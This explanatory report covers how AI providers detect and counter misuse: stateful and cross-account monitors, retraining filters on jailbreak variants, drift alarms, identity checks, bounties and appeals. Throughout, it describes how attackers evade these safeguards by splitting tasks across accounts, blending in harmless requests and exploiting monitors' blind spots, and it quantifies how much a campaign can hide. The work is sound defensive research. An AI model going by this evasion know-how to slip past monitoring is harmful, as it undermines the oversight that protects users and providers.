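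Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a clearer example of an organisation learning to get past a safeguard by trial and error. An AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique to make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. In another case, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, but they explain why it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

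### Remembering what a user asked before

Many filters judge each conversation separately, so they can miss a forbidden task that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces. Stateful monitoring judges a request together with earlier ones, from the same account or from many. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used AI to apply for remote jobs under false identities. A request for a cover letter or for help with an interview question looks innocent on its own, and the fraud becomes visible only when someone considers the requests together.

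Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a language model read them together. They scored how well it told harmful users from harmless ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This memory raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller one they had trained for the task.

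A monitor that stores only the latest requests is easier to defeat, because harmless requests replace the suspicious ones. Keeping the most suspicious requests helps, but users who mixed in many harmless ones still caused a large rise in false positives. The monitor also has to link requests from the same person, so it works poorly against someone with thousands of accounts.

### Comparing requests across accounts

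Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that works without information about who owns each account (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). An ordinary monitor first gives every request a suspicion score. The system then converts the conversation into a list of numbers representing its content and groups it with similar conversations from other accounts. If the new request is suspicious enough, or if enough moderately suspicious requests have built up in its group, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in the group together and decides whether to refuse the new one. This last step is rare, so about 99 percent of requests take hardly any longer than usual.

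To test the monitor, the researchers had one AI model divide hacking exercises into small tasks and hand them to AI agents in separate accounts. They hid these attacks among ordinary conversations, many about programming.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Attacks caught with memory | Attacks caught without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81–87%, with false positive rates of 2.4–3.1% | 75%, with a false positive rate of 2.7% |
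| 100 | 65.8%, with a false positive rate of 1.47% | 55%, with a false positive rate of 1.47% |

Memory helps, but both monitors catch fewer attacks when there is more harmless traffic to search. More harmless traffic also produces more false positives. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.47 percent means wrongly refusing a request in about 400 harmless conversations. If there were 10,000 harmless conversations for each of the 272 harmful ones, that number would rise to about 40,000.

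The study counts an attack as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests, so the attackers may have finished part of the work before being caught. The monitor with memory did catch attacks about 30 percent sooner.

Six red-teamers who could see how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking it, using 1,159 user IDs. They found ways to make related requests look unrelated, which delayed detection, and Brown and colleagues changed the design in response. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to do, because the red-teamers reused variations of the same attack across accounts. Pooling jailbreaks saves attackers a lot of work, but it also gives the monitor many similar requests to detect.

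### Honest groups that look coordinated

Many accounts may send similar requests for innocent reasons. Hundreds of students might ask about the same homework problem, or a company might run one script from several accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, argues that a monitor can't single out a campaign that looks no more unusual than the most unusual of these innocent groups.

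Khilar added 50 accounts engaged in distillation to records of real chatbot use. Khilar then ran the final design of the monitor once on 17 weeks of data not used to develop it. One campaign sent questions from a mathematics data set. Three versions of the monitor caught it in 86, 97 and 100 percent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 percent. On earlier data, monitors that judged each account separately had caught the same kind of campaign in at most 1 percent of weeks.

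These campaigns were unusually easy to find because the 50 accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts the monitor examined. On a service with 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05 percent. When the share was 2.5 percent or lower, Khilar found no version that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. A monitor that learns what is normal from recent traffic can also come to treat a campaign as normal, which sharply reduced detection in every version.

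An alarm also doesn't show that anyone is doing wrong. When a simulated group of honest people used ten accounts to test a model on a standard set of mathematics problems, they set off the alarm in 87 to 100 percent of weeks, depending on the version.

A campaign can hide by sending mostly ordinary requests, but this limits how much it gains. Khilar calculates that the number of useful requests it can add without standing out is about

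√(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α)).

Here p is the share of ordinary users' requests that would also be useful to the campaign, n is the number of requests the campaign sends, and α is the monitor's false-alarm rate. In Khilar's data, p was 1.48 percent. A campaign that sent 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks could include about 291 useful requests by matching ordinary users' rate. With α = 1 percent, it could add only about 51 more. Sending four times as many requests would only double this extra number.

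The same formula can be used to estimate how well people testing a safety filter could hide. Suppose the filter blocks one in 2,000 ordinary requests, roughly the rate Anthropic measured for its newest filter. To collect 5,000 blocked trials without standing out, a group would need to spread them over about 9.6 million requests. This assumes the monitor knows which accounts to watch and how often the filter blocks ordinary users. If it doesn't know which accounts to watch, the group could hide more easily.

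### Retraining on a few examples

Once a company has found a jailbreak, it can train its filter to block similar ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote about 1,000 variations on each kind, and the researchers trained a filter on these and on harmless requests. Jailbreaks of the same kinds then succeeded 99.6 percent less often, and altered versions that the filter hadn't seen succeeded 93.6 percent less often.

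The variations accounted for much of the filter's improvement. When the researchers trained it only on the original examples, 12 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3 percent when they used all the variations. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, although the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection.

These results are from 2024. Peng and colleagues assume the company can recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happens, and they warn that a quick response may not be enough if a single answer could cause serious harm.

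More recently, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) reports on a largely automated system that updates a filter the security company Sangfor sells to businesses. Between April and June 2026, the system successfully updated the filter for 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language for which its models wrote poor training examples. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did it by hand. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, so the company was partly assessing its own product.

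Retraining can also help honest users. The original filter wrongly blocked 67 percent of the harmless requests in one style of role-play. After training on both harmful and harmless examples of that style, it wrongly blocked 1.7 percent and still caught about 98 percent of the harmful requests.

Sangfor's staff confirm each new threat before retraining begins. This makes it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data and keeps the filter from training on its own mistakes, as a self-training detector can. But staff first need about 30 examples of the threat, and the 16 to 24 hours don't include the time spent finding them. A jailbreak that only a few people use may go unnoticed for much longer.

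Frequent updates create their own problems. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) notes that teaching a filter about a new threat can make it worse at catching old ones, while retraining it on everything is expensive. Retraining on everything is practical for Sangfor because its filter is small and the system discards many of the easier examples. *LiSA* (2026) proposes leaving the filter unchanged and updating a separate memory with corrections from users. Some of these corrections will be wrong, so the method applies a broad new rule only when enough evidence supports it.

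### Drift alarms

A company can check whether its filter's scores have changed, even though it can't count the jailbreaks the filter misses. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier set. For every possible score, the alarm calculates the share of each set at or below that score. It goes off if the largest difference between the two shares is big enough.

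The alarm detected 86.8 percent of changes and did not go off on a matching set of requests in which nothing had changed. When it used the latest 100 scores, it took about 40 requests on average to detect a change.

These changes were large because the traffic switched suddenly from harmless requests to mostly harmful ones. But a new jailbreak that makes up three in every 1,000 requests can change the share of scores below any given level by at most 0.3 percentage points. In a sample of 1,000, chance alone produces an average gap of nearly 3 points, so the alarm would almost certainly miss the jailbreak.

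Harmless changes can also trigger the alarm. False alarms became 5.4 times as common when Leong used more varied traffic without recalibrating the alarm. If a company responds to each alarm by reading conversations or making its filter stricter, honest users lose privacy or are wrongly refused more often.

Comparing two different classifiers can reveal jailbreaks tailored to one of them. A second classifier flagged 37 of 49 attacks that had fooled the first. But a simulated attacker that could see inside both classifiers and tried to fool them together succeeded on 11 of 20 requests.

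### What a refusal reveals

If refusals from the filter and the model look the same, a tester can't tell which one to target. Google hid a similar difference after journalists investigated its advertising blocklist. But vague refusals also leave honest users unsure whether to rephrase a question, complain or give up.

A company can't easily hide that a request got through, because the user sees the detailed answer. Adding random errors to the filter's decisions would slow learning too little to justify the harm. In the earlier example of a noisy search, making 10 percent of answers wrong only about doubled the number of trials. A filter with that error rate would refuse a tenth of harmless requests and let through a tenth of dangerous ones.

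Companies can delay penalties more easily than answers. People expect a chatbot to reply within seconds, but a company could wait a week before closing an account, so that testers couldn't easily tell which request led to the ban. Someone banned by mistake couldn't easily tell either, and the company would have to tolerate another week of misuse or restrict the account secretly. Facebook hid some of its responses from phishers for similar reasons.

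Companies can also make a successful trial less valuable. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which Anthropic says is less useful than the full reasoning for training another model. But honest users then have less information for checking how Claude reached an answer.

### Identity checks and access tiers

Bans work better if people can't easily open new accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an imaginary company could measure this. One team times how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The company then adds that time to the time another team spends looking for jailbreaks, once for each ban that team would have received.

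If a new account takes two hours to set up and b = 0.2, bans add an average of 24 minutes to each blocked trial. By comparison, the people who tested Anthropic's newest filter made an attempt about every 32 seconds.

But a network that opens thousands of accounts may need much less than two hours for each one. Anthropic says such networks use false identities, stolen payment cards and customers' stolen login details. A strict identity check could therefore exclude honest people who lack the right documents while professional fraudsters get through. If a network has stolen a customer's login details, banning the account also punishes that customer.

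Anthropic can ask users to prove their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and bans those who don't. This protects most people's privacy better than checking everyone, but users whom Anthropic wrongly suspects must hand over their documents or lose access.

A company can also offer tiers of access, such as a strict filter for the public and a looser one for researchers whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic expects to need both filters and trusted access for sensitive biology. Tiers may make monitoring more accurate, because once most virologists have moved to the research tier, a blocked question about viruses from an ordinary account is stronger evidence of misuse. However, students and independent scientists may find it harder to qualify than people at well-known institutions.

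The special tiers may also attract fraud. In February 2026, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited these routes.

One model's safeguards may also lead people to switch to other models. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model. It says Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Anthropic shares technical evidence about fraudulent accounts with other AI companies, much as the IRS exchanges alerts with state tax agencies. This could help companies with weaker checks, but if one company wrongly suspects an honest user, sharing could lead others to suspect that user too.

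### Buying jailbreaks and suing sellers

Bug bounties give people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it before it spreads. The hypothetical company that Clymer and colleagues describe pays for reports and also buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what an amateur might pay. It then updates its model and filters within 24 hours. Buying jailbreaks would help the company learn what people are selling, but it might also encourage sellers to look for more.

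Bounties make more sense when jailbreaks are hard to find. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $58. If the model's developer offered $15,000 for each one, people could probably find new ones faster than the company could fix them.

Paying for a discovery doesn't ensure that the finder won't use it. Anthropic describes a criminal who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the criminal had broken into and extorted. If a company requires finders to keep a discovery secret, users of other models with the same weakness may never hear about it.

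Legal action is more practical against sellers than against thousands of individual users, because sellers have to find customers and take payments. The FTC won a case against a company that sold places on strangers' credit accounts, but the case was about the company's exaggerated promises, not the practice itself. Sellers of access to AI models may be harder to identify. Anthropic says MiniMax ran one such service through a shell company that had no obvious connection to MiniMax.

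Broad laws against testing filters could also discourage people who test them in the public interest. The creators who discovered that YouTube's classifier penalised the word "gay" in titles had submitted more than 15,000 test videos, and testing on that scale could look much like an attack.

### Appeals

Users can dispute a decision about their own words much more easily than one that depends on what strangers wrote. If a monitor flags a user because her requests resemble those from 50 other accounts, the company can't show her the evidence without revealing other people's conversations. Khilar warns that monitoring a whole population may also leak private information, and recommends that a person review each case before the company takes action.

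Some ways of checking a suspicion can harm honest people before anyone decides whether they did anything wrong. Khilar simulated a provider that slows down a group of accounts at random times to see whether their work moves to other accounts. The test caught every campaign that moved its work this way, but it also wrongly flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82 to 98 percent of the time. It took about three months, during which a real team would experience repeated unexplained slowdowns.

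A company can allow appeals without revealing how its filter works, because a reviewer can read the evidence and restore an account without telling the user which request caused the ban. In the earlier example, the company wrongly closed 70,000 accounts a year. If all of those users appealed and each case took 15 minutes, the company would need about ten full-time reviewers, plus more to handle appeals from people it had rightly banned.
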